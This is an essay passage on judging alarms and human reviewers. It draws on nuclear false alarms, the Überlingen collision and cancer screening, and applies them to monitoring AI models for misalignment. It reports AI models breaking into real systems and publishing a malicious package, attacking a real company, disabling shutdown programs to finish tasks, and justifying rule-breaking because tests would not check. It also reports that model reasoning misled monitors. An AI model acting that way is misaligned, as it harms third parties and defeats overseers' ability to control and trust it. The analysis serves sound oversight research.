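The second kind of evidence, radar, takes time to arrive. Coastal radars should pick up missiles from submarines within minutes of launch, and the northern radars should pick up intercontinental missiles several minutes after that. Officers who wait for radar therefore lose some of the short time that bombers have to escape and leaders have to decide.

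The American false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 began in NORAD's computers and communications equipment, not in either kind of sensor. NORAD is the joint American and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings.

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario got into NORAD's live warning system, and the screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) contains Defence Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, received some sensor data directly and noticed the contradiction within 60 seconds. NORAD's staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute, and a threat assessment conference rejected the warning in less than six minutes. No nuclear-armed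 aircraft went on higher alert, but fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off.

The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, gives a less reassuring summary, in which eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. That is hard to reconcile with Brown's timing, and Brown was writing partly to show the president that the system had worked. Even six minutes would be a large part of the warning time for a missile from a nearby submarine.

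The June 1980 alarms came from a faulty 46-cent chip, according to GAO, which audits the US government for Congress. NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some zeros with 2s.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The bomber crews started their engines as a precaution. The display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

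Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The incident still lasted about 30 minutes, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

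The same component had caused a six-second false warning on 28 May, and it caused another false warning on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. Engineers had already changed the computer program to detect the error, but it did not do so immediately, and bomber crews started their engines again.

Using two kinds of sensor protects against mistakes in sensing, but a fault in the system that carries their data can make both appear to confirm a false alarm. Officers recognised these false alarms quickly because some data reached them by a route that bypassed NORAD's computers. However, only the satellites and one set of coastal radars sent data directly to all four main command posts. The other sensors, including the northern radars that track intercontinental missiles, sent data only to NORAD. An AI developer would have a similar weakness if a probe and a text monitor both sent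 their results through the same faulty logging program.

The repairs dealt with the shared route. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes a separate test centre, built for $16 million, that kept test data away from the live computers. NORAD also stopped using blank attack warnings to check its lines and installed a display of what it was sending to others. Strategic Air Command's duty officers had been under orders to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. New rules usually required them to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first.

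Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the officers would have recognised a real attack that came just after erroneous data. Contradictory evidence is a good reason to doubt an alarm, but once officers decide that a display is malfunctioning, they may also dismiss a true warning on it.

### When a confirmed finding does not matter

On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine-launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands as a training exercise, and the early flight path of one seemed compatible with a target in the United States. The missiles were real, so more sensors would only have confirmed the launch, but the officers needed to know where that one missile was going.

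Doctors face a similar problem, called overdiagnosis, when they find a real disease that would never have harmed the patient. In the best-known case, South Korea's government began a national cancer screening programme in 1999, and many clinics then offered an ultrasound scan of the thyroid, a gland in the neck, as a cheap extra. Ahn, Kim and Welch reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014 that doctors diagnosed thyroid cancer 15 times as often in 2011 as in 1993, yet the death rate from the disease had hardly changed.

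The biopsies correctly identified the tumours as cancers. About a third of adults have small thyroid cancers, most of which never cause symptoms. But nearly all the South Korean patients had part or all of their thyroid removed. Many then needed hormone tablets for life, and about 2% suffered paralysis of a vocal cord. If the number of dangerous cancers stayed the same, around 14 in every 15 diagnoses in 2011 were unnecessary.

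In the break-even formula, the probability of disease was close to 100%, but B, the benefit of responding, was close to zero for most patients. Another biopsy could not have revealed this low benefit, which became clear only when researchers compared diagnoses with deaths across the whole population.

AI developers can also confirm large numbers of minor findings. Anthropic used language models to search training records for biased reasoning, in which a model recognises a constraint and then justifies not following it. The searches flagged roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes in five recent models. In the most common type, the model decided that breaking a rule was acceptable because the tests would not check for it. These are cases of misalignment, but they are too common for a developer to halt training over each one.

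The thyroid comparison supports a mild response to such findings only up to a point. Doctors can follow patients for decades and examine the thyroids of people who died of something else. AI developers have no such records of what minor misbehaviour leads to. Anthropic could not tell how closely the mild cases were related to a serious one, and its other research suggests that models can become seriously misaligned after learning to cheat in flawed training tasks. It makes sense to repair the tasks, track the number of cases, and reserve drastic responses for behaviour that could do real damage.

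### Which AI detectors fail together

Two AI detectors may share the model under examination, the text they read, their training data or the people who interpret their results. Any of these can produce the same false alarm twice, or the same miss. After a text monitor flags a session, the possible second checks overlap with it to very different degrees:

| Second check | What it shares with the first | Likely shared mistake |
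|---|---|---|
| The same monitor again | Everything except chance variation | Almost any false alarm |
| A monitor built on another company's model | The transcript, and much of the public text used in training | Treating fiction or an authorised security exercise as misconduct |
| The same monitor without the model's written reasoning | The monitor and the record of actions | Treating harmless actions as dangerous |
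| A probe of the model's activations | The session, and perhaps the labelled training examples | Reacting to the topic of deception when there is none |
| A rerun with one detail changed | The model and the earlier part of the session | Mistaking an artificial situation for a realistic one |

The most useful evidence on this comes from four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that the internet was simulated.

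Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the record of that incident. When the record included the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The monitor's judgment was therefore not independent when it had read the model's own explanation.

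However, removing the reasoning can also make a monitor miss an incident. In another case, an unreleased research model broke into an outside company's system, then recognised that the company was real and wrote about the harm. The monitor did not flag the actions themselves and caught the incident only because of what the model had written. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either version raised an alarm. This would use more computing and cause more false alarms, but each version would catch an incident that the other missed.

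A fresh copy of the same model can also be a useful check. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only about 1% of them as real. The copies had the same weights, so the difference must have come from what the model had already read and done in the session. Hiding that history from a reviewer may therefore matter more than finding a reviewer with different training.

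White-box methods are less independent than they appear. Anthropic translated Mythos 5's activations into words and found signs of "this is real" at 44 of the 234 actions where the model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated. When the model answered later questions, the translations sometimes described it as building a justification for continuing. That could reveal a hidden motive, but the model was then writing an argument for continuing, so the translations may only have described the text. Anthropic gave more weight to cases where a second interpretability tool gave a matching result, though both tools read the same activations. It called the combined evidence weak.

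Developers can measure some of this overlap by collecting sessions that set off the first detector but that staff have established to be harmless, then counting how many also set off the second. If the second detector repeated 25 of 50 false alarms, the true share would probably lie between 36% and 64%, which is precise enough to show that the errors are not independent. Measuring how many true alarms the second detector confirms is harder because there are too few established cases.

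### Rerunning an incident with one thing changed

Unlike doctors and missile officers, AI developers can put a model back into the same situation, change one detail and see whether it behaves differently. This can test an explanation for an alarm, which a second detector usually can't do.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, published in 2025, used this method on an apparent case of a model resisting shutdown. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that some models sabotaged a shutdown program while working through a series of maths problems. In DeepMind's version, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to request each problem with a command. After the third request, a notice said that the next one would shut down the machine, which would stop the model from submitting its answers. The researchers counted any response other than immediately making that request as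 a failure to comply, and they ran each version 1,000 times:

| What the researchers told Gemini | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after it is wiped | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting the answers | 100% |

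When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or save its progress. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied with the clearer instructions in all 500 runs each. The researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive. A strong survival drive should have produced at least some resistance when the model was about to be wiped.

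The experiment could not rule out a weak tendency to resist shutdown. A thousand runs without resistance are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, and all of them used the same wording. Palisade's own clearer instructions had reduced resistance without eliminating it, and Google DeepMind confirmed that Palisade's wording worked less well. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, a 2026 paper based on more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, also found that compliance depended on how strong and clear the instruction was and where it appeared. Gemini also often suspected that the shutdown notice was part of a puzzle, so its behaviour in this test may reveal little about what it would do if the threat seemed real.

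One reader objected that clear instructions might outweigh a model's reasons for avoiding shutdown without removing those reasons. An AI that resists shutdown to finish a task already shows the pattern that worries many safety researchers, since shutdown would interfere with almost any task. A defender of the study replied that the narrow motive of finishing a task fully explained the results, so they were no evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation.

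Both positions fit the data. The reruns identified what triggered the behaviour, and they suggest that a developer should first rewrite the instructions, which is far less disruptive than withholding the model. But they do not make the original alarm false. In some runs, the model tried to disable the shutdown program after the user had told it to allow shutdown, and that was an unintended means whatever the motive.

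Anthropic, by contrast, first gave a reassuring explanation of the break-ins and later replaced it with a worrying one. In July 2026, it reported finding three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were part of a simulation. In September, after finding a fourth incident and running further experiments, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and judged the behaviour misaligned. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

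The experiments on Mythos 5 measured what the model wrote separately from what it did. Just before the model committed to publishing the package, researchers added evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued towards its target about as often as before. When told unambiguously that the host was on the public internet, the model did not use that route to publish the package, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

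The same tests pointed to a different problem in Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. That model recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission. More evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a banner forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which the model engaged with the company's system from 69% to 23%, and a direct message from the operator cut it to zero. A monitor would have raised similar alarms about the two models. Both needed training to check their authorisation, but Mythos 5 also needed training to weigh evidence more honestly.

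Anthropic could not establish whether Mythos 5 knew that it was causing real harm, and it found no single cause in the model's training. Its researchers relied heavily on language models to classify the results and could not check every classification by hand, so Anthropic was more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage. It also gave METR access to the transcripts and to its staff for a separate investigation. This avoids the problem of shared reviewers, but both investigations still relied on the same records.

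A developer can decide whether to release a model without settling what it believed, because the decision depends mainly on what the model will do next. To test this, Anthropic built simulated versions of the security exercise. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was fake. They were right in these tests, so it remains uncertain how often they would mistake the real internet for a fake environment and act the same way.

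## Deciding what people do when the alarm sounds

The person on duty often has to act before anyone can confirm an alarm. An organisation can tell that person to follow the alarm at once or to judge it first. The best-known argument for judging it first comes from missile warning, and the one for following it at once comes from aviation.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

The Soviet Union's early-warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), watched American missile fields from the side so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. This angle reduced the risk of mistaking sunlit clouds or snow for a launch, as Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The military accepted the system for service only in December 1982. By the following September it had seven working satellites, according to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025).

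Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm went off at Serpukhov-15, the satellites' control centre near Moscow. The computer had registered a missile launch in the United States. It soon registered four more, which raised the warning to a missile attack. The computer gave the data its highest reliability rating. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. The satellite's pictures did not confirm a launch, which Chatham House attributes to poor weather.

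Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false, though he later put the odds at 50/50. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and he knew the new satellites were unreliable because he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. Even the top reliability rating made him suspicious, because he doubted that a detection in those conditions could be so reliable.

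Petrov also had no confirmation from radar, but at first this was only weak evidence of a false alarm because, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) points out, radar would have picked up the missiles only minutes later. The small number of missiles, five, was better evidence. Suppose a real attack would start with so few missiles 1 time in 50, and a malfunction would show so few half the time. Seeing only five would then divide the odds of an attack by 25.

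Investigators found that the software had misread the satellite's signal. The sun, the satellite and the missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor. A program that should have filtered out such reflections failed, according to RFE/RL.

### Whether Petrov prevented a war

Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, believed that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if their officers had reported an attack and they had only minutes to decide. Blair (2007) described both countries' forces as set up to fire before incoming missiles landed. He thought the decision was so nearly automatic that it amounted to "going to war by checklist". If he was right, an officer who confirmed the alarm could have started a sequence that leaders were unlikely to stop.

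Podvig thinks this danger is exaggerated. Forden reports Petrov's statement that he refused to pass the alarm on, but Podvig believes the system had already sent it up the chain automatically. The command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff all stood above Petrov's. If all three had believed the alarm, they and the political leaders would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but did not launch anything. The leaders would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

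Soviet planners had practical reasons for this. They had no radars far enough forward to give them much warning, and they expected enough of their missiles to survive an attack that they could still strike back.

Other false alarms support Podvig's account. In January 1978, the commander of a radar unit in the Far East demonstrated the system to a visiting party official by running its computer in training mode, without telling headquarters. The General Staff received a warning of a Chinese missile attack. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and no one started the procedure for retaliation.

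Petrov was therefore probably not the last barrier to a war. But Podvig's evidence comes mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, and frightened leaders might not have followed their doctrine. Writing for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, Podvig accepts that no one knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles if the reflections had looked like hundreds of launches.

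Some Russian critics go further than Podvig. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) argues that Petrov's duty was to report the alarm, and that a higher centre would then have checked it against other sensors. It adds that his story changed between interviews, including on whether he was allowed to use what the operators saw on their screens. Podvig sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account. He considers Petrov's decision courageous because the system's designers took pride in leaving the assessment to computers.

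The Petrov incident shows that a person can catch an error that a machine's own checks missed, but not how often people will do so. An officer who would make the right call in only one such crisis out of ten could still get the first one right. Petrov was also on duty by chance, covering for a sick colleague.

A bigger problem is that every missile alarm so far has been false, so an officer who dismissed them all without checking would have a perfect record. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and staff at all but one recognised it as a mistake. That is reassuring about false orders, but it doesn't show how many would have obeyed a real one.

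### The collision over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were flying towards the same point over southern Germany at 36,000 feet. Both carried TCAS, the collision avoidance system. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the American aviation regulator, gives the sequence:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory in both cockpits |
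| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 19 | The controller tells the Tupolev that the other aircraft is on its right, when it is on its left |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS and the Tupolev's pilots followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board died.

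The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not get through by phone. In the Tupolev, the copilot twice pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German investigation, found that no one in the cockpit took up the objection.

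The two TCAS units had coordinated their instructions by radio, so the order to climb implied that the other aircraft was probably being told to descend. The controller's display showed neither instruction. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller missed the message.

Each crew had followed its training. The Tupolev's manual gave priority to the controller, while the Boeing's airline taught its pilots to follow TCAS. Investigators therefore blamed contradictory rules as well as the failures in Zurich. They recommended that pilots follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would be too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, strengthened its procedures, and the changes took effect in November 2003.

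The danger was already known from a near miss in January 2001, when a Japanese controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its pilots obeyed the controller instead of TCAS, and the other aircraft also descended, as its own TCAS had instructed. The 747's crew dived suddenly to avoid a collision, seriously injuring nine people.

Pilots do not always obey a clear rule. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, describe a European study of radar recordings covering nine million flight hours. The study classified only 38% of resolution advisories as followed. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international controllers' federation (IFATCA), adds that pilots manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34% of cases.

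Some of those pilots were probably slow to respond, because the results were much better 12 seconds after the advisory. Even then, pilots failed to fly almost a third of the advisories correctly. FlightGlobal reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation that ran the study, could not directly determine whether these responses had made flying less safe.

### When a person should be able to overrule an alarm

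The choice between obeying an alarm and checking it first depends on how much harm the check prevents and how much it causes. As before, P is the probability that the alarm is true, B is the benefit of responding to a real case, and C is the cost of responding to a harmless one. Let r be the share of false alarms that the person correctly dismisses. Let L be the share of the benefit that is lost because the person dismisses real alarms or takes too long. Checking first is better when

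r × (1 − P) × C > L × P × B

In a cockpit, an unnecessary climb does little harm and delay can be fatal. Suppose that only 1 advisory in 1,000 prevents a collision, and that a collision is a million times as bad as an unnecessary climb. Even if pilots recognised every unnecessary advisory, checking would be worthwhile only if it reduced the safety benefit of the advisories by less than 0.1%. Pilots cannot check an advisory that reliably in the five seconds they have to respond.

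For missile warning, C could be a nuclear war started by mistake. L is small if the country can still retaliate after the first explosions, which is why the dispute over Soviet doctrine matters.

The value of r depends on whether the person knows something that the machine does not use. Petrov knew how a first strike would probably look and how unreliable the satellites were. The Tupolev's crew had less information than TCAS about what the other aircraft would do, and some of what the controller told them was wrong. The exception for dangerous manoeuvres also makes sense, because a pilot may see an obstacle that TCAS does not detect.

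A reviewer with no extra information is of little use. For example, someone who dismisses half of all alarms at random has an r of 0.5 and an L of 0.5. Under the formula, checking is then worthwhile only when C is so high, or P so low, that it would be better not to respond to the alarms at all.

For the invented detector, an alarm has a 27% chance of being true. Suppose a reviewer correctly dismisses 90% of false alarms but also dismisses 10% of true ones. If the response is a week of testing, with B at 49 units and C at 1, the review saves about 0.7 units per alarm and loses 1.3, so the developer should start the tests without waiting for the reviewer. If the response is to scrap the version, C rises to 49, and the review saves 32 units per alarm and still loses 1.3. A person should therefore decide whether to scrap it. If the model is already in use, the developer should pause it until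 that decision is made.

### Ignoring alarms that are usually false

All of this depends on reviewers paying attention. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites several studies in which people responded more slowly or less often after frequent false alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots complied less with traffic alerts as false ones became more common.

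Air traffic controllers seem to cope better with false alerts. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts from actual operations at five American facilities. They recorded whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course and how quickly the controller responded. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond late, and aircraft there were no more likely to come too close together.

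The most likely explanation is that controllers watch the traffic themselves. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often acted before the alert sounded, so they were not relying on it to notice a problem. With only five facilities to compare, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

False alerts can do harm even if people still respond. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) found that 99.9% of the conflict alerts they analysed were false. Of the 26 controllers they surveyed, 19 said false alerts increased their workload and 10 said they were less aware of the traffic situation.

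People who review misalignment alerts are probably more like the student pilots than the controllers. They usually see only the sessions that a monitor flags, so they have no independent knowledge of what the model has been doing. Showing them some unflagged sessions from the same model would help them recognise its normal behaviour.

### Missing rare cases and trusting wrong advice

People are also more likely to miss things they seldom find. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the women had cancer, and they missed 12%.

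This resembles a stricter threshold, which does harm when a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

How much this affects an AI reviewer depends on the predictive value of the alarms. If 27% of alarms are true, real cases are common enough for the reviewer to expect them, but if only 1 in 1,000 is true, real cases are even rarer than the targets a radiologist looks for.

Developers could also use tests to select reviewers. In a laboratory search task, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* found that people who did well when targets were common tended to raise fewer false alarms when targets were rare. The correlation was only moderate (−0.32), and recognising deception in a long transcript may take different skills.

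Another danger is that reviewers will accept whatever the machine suggests. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system, and the researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The radiologists gave the correct rating this often:

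| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. No patient depended on these ratings, so the radiologists may have been less careful than usual.

Telling people how accurate the machine is may not solve the problem. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* compared people who knew the accuracy of a computer aid with people who did not. Those who knew raised more false alarms when the aid was 33% or 66% accurate, but the two groups did not differ when it was 83% accurate.

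It is safer for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the monitor's result. This way, they have to examine the evidence themselves, and the developer can measure how often they change their minds after seeing the result. This takes longer, so it suits decisions about model versions better than urgent alerts.

### Letting the score decide how many people look

AI can help reviewers without replacing their judgement. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

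Hernström and colleagues reported the detection results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, and Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 on interval cancers, which women discover between screening rounds:

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
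| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to show that the AI-supported method was not meaningfully worse. The radiologists could also see the program's scores and marks, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from assigning a second reader more selectively.

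An AI developer could likewise send the highest-scoring alerts to two reviewers who work separately, and the rest to one. The model would stay paused if either reviewer wanted it to. But in the Swedish trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores. No company can have a person read tens of millions of sessions, so reviewers might never see a misaligned session with a low score.

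### Approving whatever an agent asks

Many users of AI agents already act as reviewers, because the agent asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In *Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding tool approved 93% of these requests. The company warned that people stop paying close attention after approving so many.

That is a plausible worry, but the approval rate alone doesn't prove it. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful user might reject those 10 and another 60 that were unhelpful but harmless. A careless user might reject 70 at random and stop fewer than one harmful request on average. Both would approve 93% of requests. To tell them apart, a developer would have to know how many harmful requests each user approved.

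Experienced users also seem to supervise differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have replaced routine approval with watching for trouble, which is a better use of attention if they notice the trouble in time.

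Anthropic's solution was to let a classifier approve most actions and block suspicious ones. The classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. Without a comparable figure for human approvers, it is unclear whether the classifier improves safety. But it leaves people with far fewer requests to judge, and they are more likely to read each one if they get ten a day instead of several hundred.

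Staff who review misalignment alerts face the same pressure when they respond to nearly every alert the same way. A company can counter it by limiting how many alerts each person handles and by making the safer option the default. OpenAI's 30-minute rule makes pausing the default, so a tired or absent reviewer causes an unnecessary pause instead of an unexamined approval.

Reviewers should also have to write down why they are clearing an alert, so that a colleague can test the reason. For example, a reviewer might write, "The model believed it was in a simulation." That explanation misled Anthropic's monitor, and Anthropic mistakenly relied on it in its first account of the break-ins by Claude models, so a company might require evidence from outside the model's reasoning before accepting it.

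### Authority and independence

A reviewer who can only recommend a pause may end up like the Tupolev's copilot, who was right but had no effect. Since a short pause does little harm, any qualified person on duty should be able to order one without asking a manager. Restarting the work should require a second person's agreement, because a mistake there could let a dangerous model continue.

The rules also need to specify whose decision prevails. At Überlingen, two reasonable instructions led to a fatal collision because the crews had learned different priorities about which to follow. If a monitor pauses a training run and an engineer restarts it because a project manager says the alarm is false, the company has the same problem. It should settle the order of authority in advance and practise it with everyone who might be involved.

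The person who clears a serious alarm should not be responsible for meeting the release date. A reviewer whose bonus or promotion depends on the release has an incentive to consider only the company's losses, perhaps without realising it, and so to demand stronger evidence of a problem than the public would want.

Completely independent reviewers can also cause problems. They may pause work too often because they don't bear the consequences of delay, and they may not understand the ordinary quirks of a model they don't work on. One compromise is to let the independent reviewer impose a pause of a day or two, then require a joint decision to extend it. The model's developers can contribute what they know, but they should not be able to end the pause alone.

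### Protecting people who make the call

Petrov's superiors first praised him and, by his account, promised him a reward. They later reprimanded him over paperwork and reassigned him. He said in 2004 that decorating him would have meant blaming someone for the faulty system, above all its eminent designers. PIR Center disputes his account and says that he lost his post for disclosing the incident without permission. Either way, his correct decision embarrassed powerful people and did little to help his career.

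An AI reviewer could face the same resentment for either decision. Stopping a training run over a false alarm may cost millions of dollars, while overruling an alarm may offend the team that built the detector. If only one decision puts reviewers' careers at risk, they will lean towards the other.

Aviation has tried to reduce the fear of reporting. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system for American pilots and controllers to report safety problems. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

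California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, protects employees of AI developers from retaliation if they are responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. However, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the act or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. A reviewer whose only evidence is one alarm that is 27% likely to be true might not meet that test.

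The law also does little to protect someone who wrongly clears an alarm in good faith. Companies would have to provide that protection themselves by judging the decision on the evidence available at the time. If reviewers correctly estimate that each alarm in a group has a 4% chance of being true and clear them all, about 1 in 25 of those decisions will be wrong. Punishing reviewers for those errors would teach others never to clear an alarm, however weak it was.

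## Finding out what the alarm misses

People discover false alarms by investigating them, but a miss gives them nothing to investigate, so a detector that misses most real cases can appear to work perfectly. To count misses, an organisation needs another way of finding real cases that works whether or not the alarm sounded.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

Breast screening programmes can learn about many of the cancers they miss because these later cause symptoms and are diagnosed as interval cancers, before the next mammogram is due. In Britain, screening centres and cancer registries regularly exchange records, so researchers can match diagnoses to earlier clear results. Bennett, Sellars and Moss (2011), in *Interval cancers in the NHS breast cancer screening programme*, counted 0.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the first year after a clear result, 1.13 in the second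 and 1.22 in the third.

Researchers estimate the sensitivity of a screening programme by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by that number plus the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, radiologists screened 99,013 women and found 704 cancers. Another 162 appeared within two years, so the programme's sensitivity was 704 out of 866, or 81%.

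That figure is approximate. Some interval cancers develop after the mammogram, so no reader could have seen them on it, and the higher rates in the second and third years suggest this is common. Other missed cancers cause no symptoms before the next screening, and the programme then counts them as detected.

*Association between Screening Mammography Recall Rate and Interval Cancers* (Burnside, Vulkan and colleagues, 2018) used these records to examine whether recalling fewer women leads to more misses. It covered 5,126,689 screenings of British women aged 50 to 70 at 84 units between 2005 and 2008, with three years of follow-up. Recall rates averaged 4.56% and ranged from 1.64% to 8.42%. *Less isn't always more with breast screening recall rate* (Ridley) reports that the units found 41,324 cancers at screening and that 15,867 appeared later.

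Units that recalled more women had fewer interval cancers, about one fewer for every 80 to 84 extra recalls. The confidence interval is much wider, corresponding to about 54 to 190 extra recalls. The number of extra recalls per interval cancer avoided was 55 to 58 among women aged 65 to 69 and 89 to 96 among those aged 50 to 54.

This study measured what happened in ordinary practice, whereas in the Dutch study, radiologists reread old mammograms. But nobody assigned the recall rates at random, so units that recalled more women may also have had better equipment or more skilled readers.

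Burnside and her colleagues concluded that programmes should consider a minimum recall rate. Britain had maximum recall targets of 7% for a first screening and 5% for later ones but no agreed minimum, according to Radiology Today's *Fewer Recalls Associated With Higher Rates of Interval Breast Cancers*. A unit could meet those targets by recalling very few women, even if it missed many cancers. A limit on false alarms in AI monitoring has the same weakness, so a developer that sets one should also require the monitor to catch a minimum share of known cases.

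### When only the alarms are investigated

Interval cancers are useful because they occur in women whose screening results were normal. Many studies of medical tests have little information about people who test normal, because doctors rarely order a biopsy after a normal result. The resulting error is called verification bias.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients:

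| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

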